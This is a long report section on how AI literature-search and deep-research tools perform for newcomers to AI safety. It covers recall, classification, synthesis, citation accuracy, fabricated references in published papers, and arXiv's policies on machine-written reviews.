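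The comparison with the rerankers is less convincing. The judge read the full text of the citing paper and the title and abstract of the candidate, and scored how well their topics matched. The rerankers used the same material and, in the simplest case, picked the candidates whose text was most similar to the citing paper's, so their high scores are unsurprising. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that they used one judge and didn't check its ratings against human ones. They also say that the ratings measure one aspect of a citation's quality and aren't an overall judgement of the human lists.

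They also found that human authors cite direct collaborators 2.5 times as often as the best rerankers do. They count a paper as a direct collaborator's if it shares at least one author with the citing paper, so this largely measures self-citation. Such papers made up 5.1% of human references and about 2% of the rerankers' choices. Papers by the authors' other past co-authors made up 7.0% of human references and 5.0% to 5.4% of the rerankers' choices.

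These differences are real but too small to explain why half of the human references scored low, and the judge rated the self-citations slightly higher on average than the rest. Authors know their own work best, and in a small subfield it may be among the most relevant. Still, a newcomer who relies on one group's bibliography will find somewhat more of that group's work than they would through a neutral search, and a program that follows bibliographies starts from the same lists.

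### Telling a discussion from a mention

Once a tool has the papers, it has to identify the ones that matter. Al Kalbani and colleagues gave all 102 articles to Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions from documents the user uploads. Each tool filled in a table with one row per article. One column recorded whether the article discussed the Spanish plume substantially or only mentioned it.

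Claude Code, NotebookLM and Codex all correctly identified the 18 substantial articles. But Claude Code also classed 40% of the 84 passing mentions as substantial, NotebookLM 77% and Codex 79%. For Codex and NotebookLM, overall agreement with the human classification was barely better than chance. Every quotation that Codex and Claude Code gave in the table was word for word, so a tool may quote a paper accurately and still be wrong about whether it discusses the subject in any depth.

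The tools also recorded which meaning of "Spanish plume" each article used, since some authors mean a stream of dry air and others the wider weather pattern. Their answers matched the human database for 64% to 75% of articles, depending on the tool and the meaning. A newcomer to AI safety needs help with a similar task, because the meanings of terms such as "scalable oversight" and "feature" also vary between papers.

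In *SciLitBench*, Zabaleta and Lin (2026) tested 22 open-weight models on a review of research about automating reviews and found a similar tendency to include too much. When the best models voted on which papers belonged, based on titles and abstracts, they kept every relevant paper in the test set, but nearly three-quarters of the papers they kept were irrelevant. This is sensible for a systematic review, because people check the results afterwards and the vote cut their work by about 90%, but a newcomer who gets a reading list from a chatbot usually won't check it.

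Even that cautious filter missed some relevant papers. The researchers checked 500 of the 36,816 records that the models had rejected and found two relevant ones. At that rate, the models would have rejected about 150 relevant records in total, compared with the 1,819 that the researchers confirmed as relevant, although an estimate from two cases is very rough.

The same models did worse at extracting information from full papers. They got the publication year right 97% of the time, but the strongest model recovered only 30% of the evaluation evidence and 25% of the limitations that human annotators had recorded. These models are weaker than the best available in December 2026. Still, newcomers can't supply missing limitations from their own knowledge, and a review that omits three-quarters of them will make a subfield's methods look more settled than they are.

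Asking the same question more than once can reveal some of these mistakes. In another experiment, Romanov and colleagues had models answer yes-or-no questions about ten papers on brain organoids, which are small lab-grown versions of brain tissue. When all five runs of a model agreed, the answer matched the human reviewers' answer 93% of the time, but when the runs split three to two, the majority answer matched only 55% of the time. Asking five different models worked better than asking one model five times.

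### Accurate summaries with little insight

To test synthesis, Al Kalbani and colleagues asked the same three tools to write about the 102 articles under ten themes. Two experts, Schultz and a severe-storms researcher who hadn't worked on the original review, then scored the results without knowing which tool had written each one. Both found the syntheses largely accurate but scored every tool lower for insight than for accuracy. The second expert called the results "fine, but quite uninsightful".

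The two experts gave identical scores only 24% of the time. Schultz ranked Claude Code clearly first and Codex last, while the other expert put Codex slightly ahead, so the test doesn't support a ranking of the tools. The prompt may also have held the tools back. It had many rules against unsupported statements and nothing that encouraged interpretation, so cautious summary was the safest way to follow it.

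All three tools described areas of agreement with more confidence than the articles justified, and NotebookLM described "absolute consensus". The prompt can't explain this, because it instructed the tools not to call anything a consensus unless the sources demonstrated one. Misjudging passing mentions could contribute, because a tool that counts every article using a phrase as a discussion of it will find far more agreement than exists, but nobody has tested that link.

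Some errors came from the literature itself. One synthesis described the plume as a warm, moist layer, but in the original 1968 definition it is warm, dry air above a moist layer. Several of the articles make the same mistake, so checking the citations would not have caught it.

The tools did better at proposing future work. Codex and Claude Code identified several of the same gaps as the human review, including the lack of a clear definition of the plume and the need to study plume events that didn't produce storms. NotebookLM only repeated gaps already named in the articles. The human review may have been in the models' training data, since it had been public for more than a year.

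### What experts and non-experts notice

An older experiment, *Exploring the Dilemma of AI Use in Medical Research and Knowledge Synthesis* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2025), compared how experts and non-experts react to a generated review. In February and March 2025, four eye researchers had four deep-research products write reviews of oculomics, the study of what the eye can reveal about general health. They chose the best output, from OpenAI's Deep Research, for assessment.

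Non-experts struggled to tell the generated article from a human-written one, and one of them praised it for explaining a complex topic "in a very smooth and understandable way". The experts were also impressed. One thought it would probably get into a mid-tier journal. Another wanted more synthesis and critical appraisal, but added that most human reviews also lack these and "are not as good as this".

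However, the experts also found invented references and factual errors that the non-experts had missed. The article described clinical trials that didn't exist and claimed that no AI device in the field had regulatory approval, when some had. It sometimes paraphrased earlier reviews instead of using the original studies. Without a list of essential papers in the prompt, the tool included landmark work only some of the time, so the researchers had to supply one, which a newcomer can't do.

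This was a commentary with a few quoted reactions and no scores. The models are nearly two years old, and current ones probably make fewer of these errors, but the difference between the two groups of readers doesn't depend much on the model. Newcomers are non-experts, so their impression that a review is clear and complete is weak evidence that it is.

### OpenScholar and answers that experts prefer

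Experts have preferred a machine's answers to human ones in at least one larger test. Akari Asai, Hannaneh Hajishirzi and colleagues presented OpenScholar, an open-source system for answering questions about scientific literature, in *Nature* in February 2026. It retrieves passages from 45 million open-access papers, drafts an answer, and then assesses and revises the draft, according to Nature Asia's press release on the paper, *Computer science* (2026).

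The team also built a benchmark, ScholarQABench. Its computer science part has 100 questions written by PhD-level experts, each with a detailed guide to what a good answer contains. OpenScholar beat GPT-4o on correctness by 6.1% and PaperQA2, another literature tool, by 5.5%. GPT-4o and PaperQA2 are now old systems. *Now in Nature* (2026), from Ai2, the institute that developed OpenScholar with the University of Washington, describes later tools that build on OpenScholar.

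In a separate comparison, 16 scientists preferred OpenScholar's answers to those of human experts 51% of the time, according to the University of Washington's *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research and cites sources* (2026). Times Higher Education's *New chatbot 'outperforms PhDs on literature reviews'* (2026) reports that they preferred a second version's answers to the experts' 70% of the time, and ChatGPT's 31% of the time. The scientists mainly liked the breadth and depth of the information. But the human answers averaged 424 words, while those of the two OpenScholar versions averaged 706 and 1,447, so the system had room to cover more. Answering specific questions is also a less demanding test of synthesis than surveying a whole subfield.

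Weiss and colleagues later rescored OpenScholar's published answers to the benchmark's 42 questions about machine learning and AI. The answers scored 0.67 out of 1 overall, and 0.58 on the points the guides listed as essential. An answer can therefore please an expert reader and still leave out much of what another expert considered necessary.

### Which results should carry over to AI safety

The library login will probably matter less for AI safety, because most of the research is free to read. AI governance may be an exception, since some of it appears in law and social science journals that charge for access. Tools can also have trouble reading free pages, as Claude Code did with the meteorological society's website. Most AI safety research is also recent, and recency helped the tools in the Spanish plume test.

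Snowballing should work well for the part of the field that is on arXiv. But Sahu and colleagues excluded references to work that wasn't on arXiv, so their 80% recall figure doesn't cover forum posts or laboratory notes, many of which lack the reference lists that snowballing needs. For someone entering a subfield that publishes much of its theory on forums, recall could be far lower than 80%, even with a very good program.

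The reading and synthesis results are more likely to apply to AI safety, because the tools already had every article in those tests and paywalls didn't affect them. Reading and synthesis may even be harder in AI safety. "Alignment" and "interpretability" appear in the introductions of many papers that contribute little to either, so a tool that can't distinguish a mention from a discussion will overstate how much work there is on a question. A tool that overstates agreement could tell a newcomer that interpretability researchers agree that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer, when Barez and colleagues describe that as a largely untested assumption.

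## How often are the citations wrong?

A citation can refer to a work that doesn't exist, get the details of a real work wrong, or refer to a real work that doesn't support the claim. A tool that rarely makes one of these errors may often make another, so a single figure for "citation accuracy" can mislead.

*Deep Research Agents* (Wong, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Keplinger and colleagues had five deep-research assistants write a literature review in dermatology. About 95% of the references from OpenAI's Deep Research led to an identifiable work, and about 70% were correct in every detail. Yet more than half of its cited statements contained at least one subtle inaccuracy or misrepresentation of the source. A reader who checked only that each reference existed might well have missed these errors. Roughly half of the references from Gemini and Perplexity had fake authors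 or titles. These were 2025 products, and results vary from one report to the next. Wong and colleagues found no citation errors in a single OpenAI report they checked on cancer biomarkers.

Wrong details in references to real works are often the most common error and usually the least harmful. For *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, five graders asked ChatGPT-5 about 70 orthopaedic recommendations and got 2,736 references. About 7% were fabricated, 49% were fully correct, and the other 44% referred to a real work but got something wrong. The article's ID number in the PubMed database was wrong in 37% of references, the title in 31% and the year in 7%. A wrong page number hardly matters, but a wrong title can make a reader think a real paper doesn't exist.

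### Chatbots without search

A language model without search has to reconstruct references from what it learned in training. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) checked 69,557 citations from ten such models against three scholarly databases. A program scored the best match for each citation from 0 to 100, with up to 60 points for the title and 20 each for the authors and the year. Naser counted any citation that scored below 80 as a hallucination. By this definition, the hallucination rate ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

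The definition is strict, and many of these citations had wrong details but referred to real works. About 58% of the citations counted as hallucinations scored between 65 and 79. Naser had a model with web search check 75 citations in that range, and it found 71 were real. Counting the whole range as real lowers the rates to between 9.3% and 23.8%. Only 6% of the hallucinations bore no detectable resemblance to any work in the databases. A correct reference to a forum post could also count as a hallucination if none of the three databases listed the post.

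All ten models hallucinated more when asked for recent work, probably because their training data contained less about it. The hallucination rate was 74.1% when Naser asked for significant advances from 2020 to 2025, compared with 55.0% for requests for the most important and influential papers.

Naser doesn't state which citations these two percentages cover, but they probably cover only requests to list papers from memory. The rates for individual models also include prompts that supplied a list of papers and asked the model to pick five, and nearly all of those picks should be real. That would explain why nine of the ten models were below 55%, and why the rate for all 69,557 citations together was 42%, which no mixture of 74.1% and 55.0% can produce. If the picks made up two-fifths of the total, a rate of about 65% from memory would give 39% overall, close to the actual figure. A newcomer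 who asks a chatbot for recent papers is making the kind of request that had the 74.1% rate, though that rate too includes many real papers with garbled details.

Naser tested mostly small models and left out the largest, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus. Current flagship models would probably do better, but newer models aren't always more accurate. GPT-5-mini's error rate was a quarter of GPT-4o-mini's, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than Claude Haiku 3.5.

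Naser's audit comes closer to AI safety than most. Its topics included alignment techniques for language models, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and safety benchmarks. Naser grouped these under NLP and AI, which had the lowest rate of the four fields at 26.6%, compared with 50.1% for structural engineering. However, these topics are widely discussed. Naser also summarizes an experiment by Linardon and colleagues in which GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depression and 28% to 29% of those on less familiar disorders. Someone asking about a narrow topic within scalable oversight may see a similar increase.

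Naser also tested models on questions that didn't ask for references, and none of the 3,030 answers contained an invented one. But the instructions for those questions told the models not to cite anything, so the result mostly shows that they followed instructions. It is weak evidence for Naser's conclusion that models invent references only when a user asks for them.

### What search fixes

With search, a tool can copy a reference from a record instead of reconstructing it. Tay describes one method that index-based tools may use. The database gives each passage an ID, and the model writes only that ID after a claim. Ordinary code then replaces the ID with the stored reference. If the model makes up an ID, the code finds no match and can flag it before a reader sees it. This prevents fabricated citations almost completely, but the code can't check whether the passage supports the claim.

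Medical tests suggest that search tools get far fewer citations wrong than general chatbots do. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* compared OpenEvidence, a search tool for doctors, with general chatbots. Two reviewers could verify all 47 of OpenEvidence's citations, but DeepSeek had fabricated 13 of its 39 and ChatGPT-4o had fabricated 5 of its 33.

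Fabricated references may be more common in long lists. In cardiology, *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* found none in lists of up to ten. In longer lists, ChatGPT-5 fabricated ten references (17%), all after the eleventh item and nine of them on an emerging topic. A newcomer who wants thirty papers on a young subfield might do better with several narrower requests.

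Assistants that search the open web can't check an ID against a closed database. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links that ten models gave as citations. Between 5% and 18% of each model's links were dead. Between 3% and 13% had probably never existed, since the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages, had no copy of them. The cited work may still exist, because a model can name a real paper and get its address wrong.

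On average, 10.7% of links from the two deep-research assistants were probably invented, compared with 4.8% from the eight models with ordinary search. But most of the assistants' links came from Gemini, whose rate was 13.3%, while OpenAI's was only 3.5%. The models were all from 2025 or earlier. The problem is fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program for testing links, the share of dead links in their answers fell below 1%. The program couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of links, mainly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors.

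Physicists saw a similar improvement in mid-2025. According to *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026), none of ChatGPT Deep Research's references were fabricated, and 78% were perfect.

### How a real source ends up behind the wrong claim

Search gives the model real documents, but the model can still make errors in reading them, combining them or attributing claims to them. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced where these errors arise in three open-source deep-research systems. Each system divides the work among several agents, which are separate runs of a language model. Some search and summarize pages, others turn the summaries into notes, and an "orchestrator" assembles the final report. Hirsch and colleagues compared each agent's output with the material it had received.

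The agents seemed to make far more mistakes when they combined sources than when they worked on one document at a time. In a system called MS-Agent, the agent that summarized single documents made mistakes in only 0.9% of sentences, even though it ran on GPT-5 nano, the weakest model in the system. The agent that wrote the report's chapters ran on the stronger GPT-5 mini and made mistakes in 61.6% of sentences. Similarly, in Nvidia's AI-Q system, the error rate was 3.8% when an agent extracted passages from single documents and 62.0% when it summarized all the results of a search together.

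For example, one agent might note that a probe detected deception in one kind of model. Another might merge that note with two others, and the report might end up with the claim that probes detect deception in general, linked to only one of the three papers. In AI-Q, 85% of the errors in final reports came from the orchestrator. About a third of the orchestrator's errors were statements that its material didn't support. In the rest, the material supported the statement, but the orchestrator had lost a citation or relied on a note that never had one. In those cases, the linked source doesn't support the claim, even though the claim may be true. The classifications are approximate, since a language model made them and agreed with human annotators on 76% of a sample.

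A model can also write a sentence from memory and attach a source afterwards. Al Kalbani and colleagues discuss work by van Dort and Heuss, who examined the internal workings of a model that cites retrieved passages and found that such a model can cite a passage without drawing the statement from it. Even a well-placed citation therefore doesn't prove where the statement came from.

Hirsch and colleagues tried two simple remedies. They told the orchestrator not to use uncited information, and they gave it excerpts from the sources instead of another agent's notes. These changes raised citation recall by about five percentage points, but most of the problem remained. A newcomer can gain more by using the report to choose papers and then asking for a summary of one paper at a time.

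### How many claims do the sources support?

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as deep-research agents on 130 questions from two existing benchmarks. For each claim in the resulting reports, a program followed the cited link and checked whether it worked, whether the page was on topic, and whether the page supported the claim. A language model made the last two judgements, after the researchers had reviewed 50 to 100 of its decisions on whether a page supported a claim. The table shows seven of the 11 commercial models.

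| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

All the commercial models had working links at least 94% of the time and relevant pages at least 80% of the time, but the pages supported the claims only 39% to 77% of the time. Someone who clicks a few links and finds pages on the right subject has therefore learned little about whether the claims are right. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the worst rate in Naser's audit but came second here, so how well a model does without search may not predict how well it does with search. GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below the older GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below the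 older Claude Opus 4.5.

The test probably overstates the problem somewhat. The judge failed claims it was uncertain about, as well as claims the page contradicted or didn't mention. If a passage had four sentences and one link at the end, the program checked all four against that link, although the writer may have meant it to cover only the last.

More searching made the claims less reliable. Onweller and colleagues varied the limit on tool calls, such as searches and page visits, from 2 to 150. Support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They report an average fall of 42%, but this is in percentage points, and support more than halved, from about 79% to 37%. More than half of GPT-5.4's fall came between 2 and 10 calls, while relevance stayed above 90% for both models. Onweller and colleagues think the models had too much material to combine accurately,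 which fits what Hirsch and colleagues found. It is hard to know from two models how general the effect is, but it suggests that a newcomer who chooses the longest research mode may get more of the literature and less reliable statements about it.

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested the public versions of commercial tools as of 27 August 2025 on 303 questions, 135 from experts in various fields and 168 on contested issues. It measured citation accuracy as the share of citations whose source supports the statement. OpenAI's deep-research mode with GPT-5 scored 79%, You.com's 72%, Microsoft Copilot's "Think Deeper" 62% and Perplexity's 58%. For Gemini, the paper gives 50.3% in its results table and 40.3% in its text. The abstract's range of 40% to 80% seems to rely on the lower number. *DeepTRACE* appeared at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, in 2026,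 but the product versions it tested are now more than a year old.

The paper also reports the share of relevant statements that none of a tool's listed sources supported, which ranged from 12.5% for OpenAI's deep-research mode to 97.5% for Perplexity's. Perplexity's figure is hard to reconcile with a citation accuracy of 58%, so it may partly reflect a measurement problem.

Both audits use language models as judges, which limits how exact their results can be. In *DeepTRACE*, the judge's decisions correlated only 0.62 with human ones. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight judges on a deliberately difficult set of citations. The best score for deciding whether a source supports a claim was 0.75 out of 1, on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The differences between judges were within the margin of error.

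Citations that don't fully support the text aren't a new problem. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a 2023 audit in which sources fully supported only about half of the sentences from commercial AI search engines.

### Are newer models better?

No comparable audit seems to exist for the flagship models of December 2026. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares nine systems, including ChatGPT Deep Research with GPT-6. But its evaluator checks sources only for claims that could affect its judgement of a report, and these checks aren't scored separately, so the results show which reports are better overall but not how often their citations are wrong.

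Newer models have almost stopped inventing quotations, at least in medicine. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) required models to back up clinical claims with word-for-word quotes. Claude Opus 5 did this for 98% of its claims and Gemini 3.8 Flash for all of them, while the older GPT-4.1-mini did so for only 34%. A genuine quote makes a claim quicker to check, but the quote may not support it.

Recent models still exaggerate how relevant earlier papers are. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) tested how models describe earlier work on a research question. Three of the models, Astra, Luna and Sonnet, described 18% to 24% of the only partly related papers as near matches. In a separate test with supplied papers, independent checks rejected 26 of 38 claims that a paper was a near match, though the true rate is quite uncertain with so few cases.

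This kind of error could discourage a newcomer from a good thesis topic. Astra described only 8% of one set of questions as open when it searched for papers itself, but 30% when it was given the papers it had found earlier. Many of the wrong descriptions appeared in answers that acknowledged the question was open, so a reader might notice the conflict by comparing the overall answer with what it says about each paper.

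### What checking can achieve

Suppose a report on interpretability has 60 claims, each with one citation. If 94% of the links work, about four will be dead, and the reader will notice those quickly. If 77% of the sources support the claims they're cited for, about 14 claims will be unsupported. If only 39% do, about 37 will be, and nothing on the page shows which ones.

Checking all 60 could take days, so most people will check a few. If a fifth of the citations are unsupported, each random check has an 80% chance of landing on a good one. The chance that ten checks all do so is 0.8^10, or about 11%. (It is slightly lower, about 9%, in a report with only 60 citations, because each good one that the reader checks leaves fewer good ones.) The result depends heavily on the true error rate:

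| Share of citations unsupported | Chance that ten random checks find none | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 20% | 11% | 14 |
| 40% | 0.6% | 6 |

Checking ten citations is enough to expose a really bad report, but it can't show that a report is good. Even if all ten are fine, as many as a quarter of the report's cited claims could plausibly be unsupported by their sources. Spot checks also fix few errors. If 12 of 60 citations are bad, ten checks will find two of them on average and miss the other ten.

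This arithmetic also requires the checks to be random. A reader who picks the most familiar papers will probably underestimate the error rate, because models tend to be most accurate about those. It still makes sense to check separately any claim that would affect a decision, such as the claim that nobody has tried a particular method, though these checks won't give a fair estimate of the error rate.

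For reading lists from chatbots without search, Naser suggests asking several models the same question and keeping only the works that at least three of them name. Of the titles that only one model gave, 16.5% matched a real work. This rose to 87.4% for titles from two models and 95.6% for titles from three or more (91.8%, apparently, for exactly three). Asking one model three times works nearly as well, because real references tend to recur more than invented ones. Of the titles that came up at least twice, 88.9% were real.

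These rates may be too favourable. If they include the prompts with supplied lists, some of the agreement comes from models choosing among the same real papers. Models from the same company also tend to agree with each other. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano shared over half of their combined titles, compared with 15% to 25% for most pairs, so a match between them isn't independent confirmation.

Agreement between models shows only that a paper exists, since three models can name the same real paper and all misdescribe it. Filtering by agreement also discards real papers that only one model mentions, and these are likely to include new or little-known work that a newcomer can't easily find elsewhere. Looking up a paper's title is a quicker way to check that it exists, and it doesn't discard those papers.

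Programs can help with the harder question of whether a source supports a claim. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, the systems reviewed their own near-match claims and rejected 21 of the 26 wrong ones and 3 of the 12 correct ones. *ScientistCrew* (2026) describes an automated citation checker. Its developers changed some of a paper's citations to point to the wrong work, for example by citing a paper on one machine-learning technique for a claim about a related one. The checker caught every planted error in three separate runs and flagged none of the unchanged citations. A citation to the wrong paper is probably easier to detect than a claim that slightly overstates the right one, which was the most common fault in the AutoSurvey sample. A newcomer could use such a program to decide which citations to read first, but would still need to read the sources behind any claim that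 matters.

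## What do machine-written surveys do to the literature that the tools search?

People post generated reviews as papers, and scholarly indexes list them alongside everything else. Bad citations can then do more harm than they would in a review whose only reader checks them. Since a survey's title and abstract describe a whole topic, they will often match a newcomer's broad question better than any single research paper does. The newcomer's tool may then copy the survey's categories, repeat its mistakes about other papers, or follow its reference list to find more work. If somebody posts the resulting review, the next tool will find two surveys that seem to agree, although one is partly a copy of the other.

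Researchers have measured this loop fairly well for fabricated references, which a program can look up. They know much less about how copied categories and misdescribed findings spread.

### Fabricated references in the published record

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, the biology server bioRxiv, the social science server SSRN, and PubMed Central (medical and biological journal articles). A program looked up each title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, then searched Google Scholar for those it couldn't find. Some references had always failed such checks because of typos or obscure sources, so the researchers used the failure rate before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the excess. They estimated that the four collections gained 146,932 fabricated citations in 2025. Their data ended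 in August, so the estimate assumes that the trend continued to December.

By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN. Computer science and the social sciences had markedly higher rates than other fields. Most affected papers contained a few fabricated references among many real ones, so avoiding obviously bad papers wouldn't help a reader much.

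Small teams and less experienced authors were more likely to cite works that don't exist. On arXiv, last authors on affected papers had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that less experienced authors know the literature less well and so find it harder to spot a fake citation. Someone who writes a survey to learn a subfield is in the same position.

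When the author names on a fabricated reference matched real people, those people had 69% more publications and 58% more citations than authors listed on comparable real references. The real references in the same papers also leaned towards prominent authors, though the evidence is only suggestive. If that pattern holds up, language models may be changing what people cite even when every reference exists.

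Screening catches only some of these errors. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of the fabricated citations in arXiv submissions get past its moderators. They also traced bioRxiv preprints to their published journal versions and found that 85% of the fabricated citations remained. Expert reviewers miss them too. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 fabricated citations from 53 papers that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted in 2025 after three to five reviewers had read each paper.

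Google Scholar lists a growing number of works that don't exist because papers cite them. Finding a title there is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be that the work is real, unless the entry leads to the actual paper. The audit accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it, so it could have missed the fabrications that other authors had copied most.

### The Lancet audit, and why the estimates differ

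In May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published a similar audit of open-access biomedical papers in a letter to *The Lancet*. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), they checked 97.1 million references and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

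Review articles had a 57% higher fabrication rate than other papers, at 16.7 per 10,000 papers against 10.6. Reviews also tend to have longer reference lists, so someone who starts with reviews can't tell from these per-paper rates whether any given reference in a review is more likely to be fake.

The letter also gives some direct evidence of the loop. In one surgical paper from 2025, 18 of 30 references were fabricated. Other articles, including systematic reviews, have already cited some of these nonexistent works, according to a press release from the University of Eastern Finland, where Topaz's co-author Laura-Maria Peltonen works. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers.

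The two audits give very different estimates for much the same journals. Topaz and colleagues found about 51 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in late 2025. Zhao and colleagues' rate for PubMed Central works out to nearly 1,400 per 10,000 papers, since papers there have about 51 references each. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) notes that the Lancet audit verified only references with a DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) or a PubMed ID. Many fabricated references probably have neither. According to Practical Neurology, Topaz's team also tested how often a flagged reference was fake, but not how many fakes they missed. Zhao and colleagues consider their figure a lower bound, but it could also be too high, because their method attributes the whole rise in untraceable titles to language models.

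Estimates of fabricated citations can be too high. In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 arXiv surveys on language models and generative AI could not be traced. After a reader's question, İlter rechecked the figure and withdrew it that November in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026). The original program had read the references from PDFs, where it joined identifiers to the words after them and mistook pieces of tables for references. Using the surveys' source files, İlter found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. Eleven of them were in two surveys, and 46 of the 50 surveys had none.

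This is the audit closest to AI safety, and it suggests that most surveys a newcomer finds on arXiv will have no fabricated references. Fabricated references can be hard to catch. One survey cited a well-known paper, Self-Refine, with its correct arXiv number but invented authors and an altered title, so a reader who followed the number would reach a real paper. İlter considers it an open question whether later authors copy such references.

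Search tools built on a scholarly index add few fabricated references of their own, as Tay confirmed in a test of 100 references, but they inherit small errors from the index. Zhao and colleagues think unsupported citations are more common than fabricated ones and harder to detect, but neither their audit nor the other two measured them. Unsupported citations could therefore be spreading from survey to survey without showing up in any of these figures.

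### Surveys that repeat one another

Copied structure may affect newcomers more than fake references do. In *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2025) compare the large number of surveys to a cyberattack that overwhelms a website with traffic. They collected 10,063 computer science surveys that appeared on arXiv from 2020 to 2024 and found that the number grew every year, more sharply around 2022 and 2023. More than five reviews of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to other software, came out within about a month.

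Lin and colleagues found that many of the surveys they suspected of being machine-written took their categories from earlier sources, including Wikipedia. They also compared ten recent surveys on one machine-learning topic and found that pairs shared an average of 60% to 70% of their references. They see this as a possible sign, though not proof, of a common machine source. Good surveys of the same narrow topic would share many references anyway, because they would all cite the main papers.

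They also warn of "literature poisoning", in which generated surveys cite one another and so make weak work more visible. They present this as a risk and don't measure how often it happens. It would affect programs like SurveyG more than some others, because SurveyG builds its storylines from papers with many citations per year. A survey that other generated surveys often cite could become one of those papers.

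Three surveys of interpretability may use the same four categories because researchers divide the field that way, or because the second and third surveys copied the first. A newcomer can get some idea of how independent the surveys are in a few minutes by checking their dates and whether the later ones cite the earliest. Lin and colleagues also worry that surveys without a serious account of open problems will lead students to think there is nothing left to explore.

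### arXiv's rule on reviews

arXiv announced its peer-review requirement for computer science reviews on 31 October 2025, and applied it to position papers, which argue for a view, as well. 404 Media reported that arXiv was receiving hundreds of reviews a month and considered many of them "little more than annotated bibliographies". By rejecting unreviewed ones outright, arXiv hoped to free its volunteer moderators for other submissions. It described this as stricter enforcement of an old rule, since it had previously accepted reviews only at its discretion, when they were of academic interest and came from known researchers. Other sections may adopt the same practice.

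One objection is that the rule hurts early-career authors. A survey is a common first project for a doctoral student, and posting it on arXiv lets people read it during the months of peer review. Established researchers can more easily do without that attention. Tay notes in *Are AI Tools Killing Review Articles?* that arXiv has also tightened its endorsement policy, under which new authors may need an established author to vouch for them. The Stanford Digital Repository responded to the review rule by inviting Stanford authors to post their surveys there instead, but an independent AI safety researcher may have no such alternative.

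arXiv published no data to support its reasons, so Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, tested them. They used a language model to sort papers into reviews (including position papers) and other papers, and then ran two detectors of machine-written text on the titles and abstracts. One of these, a commercial program called Pangram, flagged 43% of computer science reviews from 2025 and 23% of other papers. The other detector put the shares at 28% and 19%. arXiv was therefore right that generated text is more common in reviews.

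But reviews made up only about 8% of computer science papers that year. Elazar and Antoniak estimate from Pangram's results that there were 4,783 generated reviews and 26,801 other generated papers, almost six times as many. (Pangram's percentages imply somewhat higher counts but about the same ratio.) They conclude that the rule makes little sense as a way to save moderators' time.

Their argument about the workload is convincing, but the share of reviews that are machine-written should matter more to a newcomer choosing a survey than the total number of generated papers. That share is probably lower than 43%. When Elazar and Antoniak ran Pangram on full texts, it flagged only about half of the reviews it had flagged from their abstracts, so some authors probably wrote the paper themselves and used a model for the abstract. The detectors also can't distinguish a paper that a model wrote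 from one that a model helped to edit.

The rule affects some subjects much more than others. Reviews and position papers made up 49% of the Computers and Society category, compared with 6% of Machine Learning and 2% of Computer Vision. Computers and Society could lose about half its papers, although some would return after peer review. This matters for AI governance because much of the governance work on arXiv appears in that category. Elazar and Antoniak also found that 60% of papers labelled "safety research" by OpenAlex were reviews, the highest share of any topic they list. But the label may cover other kinds of safety, so the figure is weak evidence about AI safety in particular.

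### The one-year suspension

In May 2026, arXiv added a penalty for authors who submit model output without checking it. CERN Courier (2026) quotes arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, saying that a one-year suspension requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". Such evidence includes fabricated references and leftover model comments, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers. arXiv usually holds all co-authors responsible. After the suspension, it may accept only peer-reviewed work from them, typically until they have submitted three such papers.

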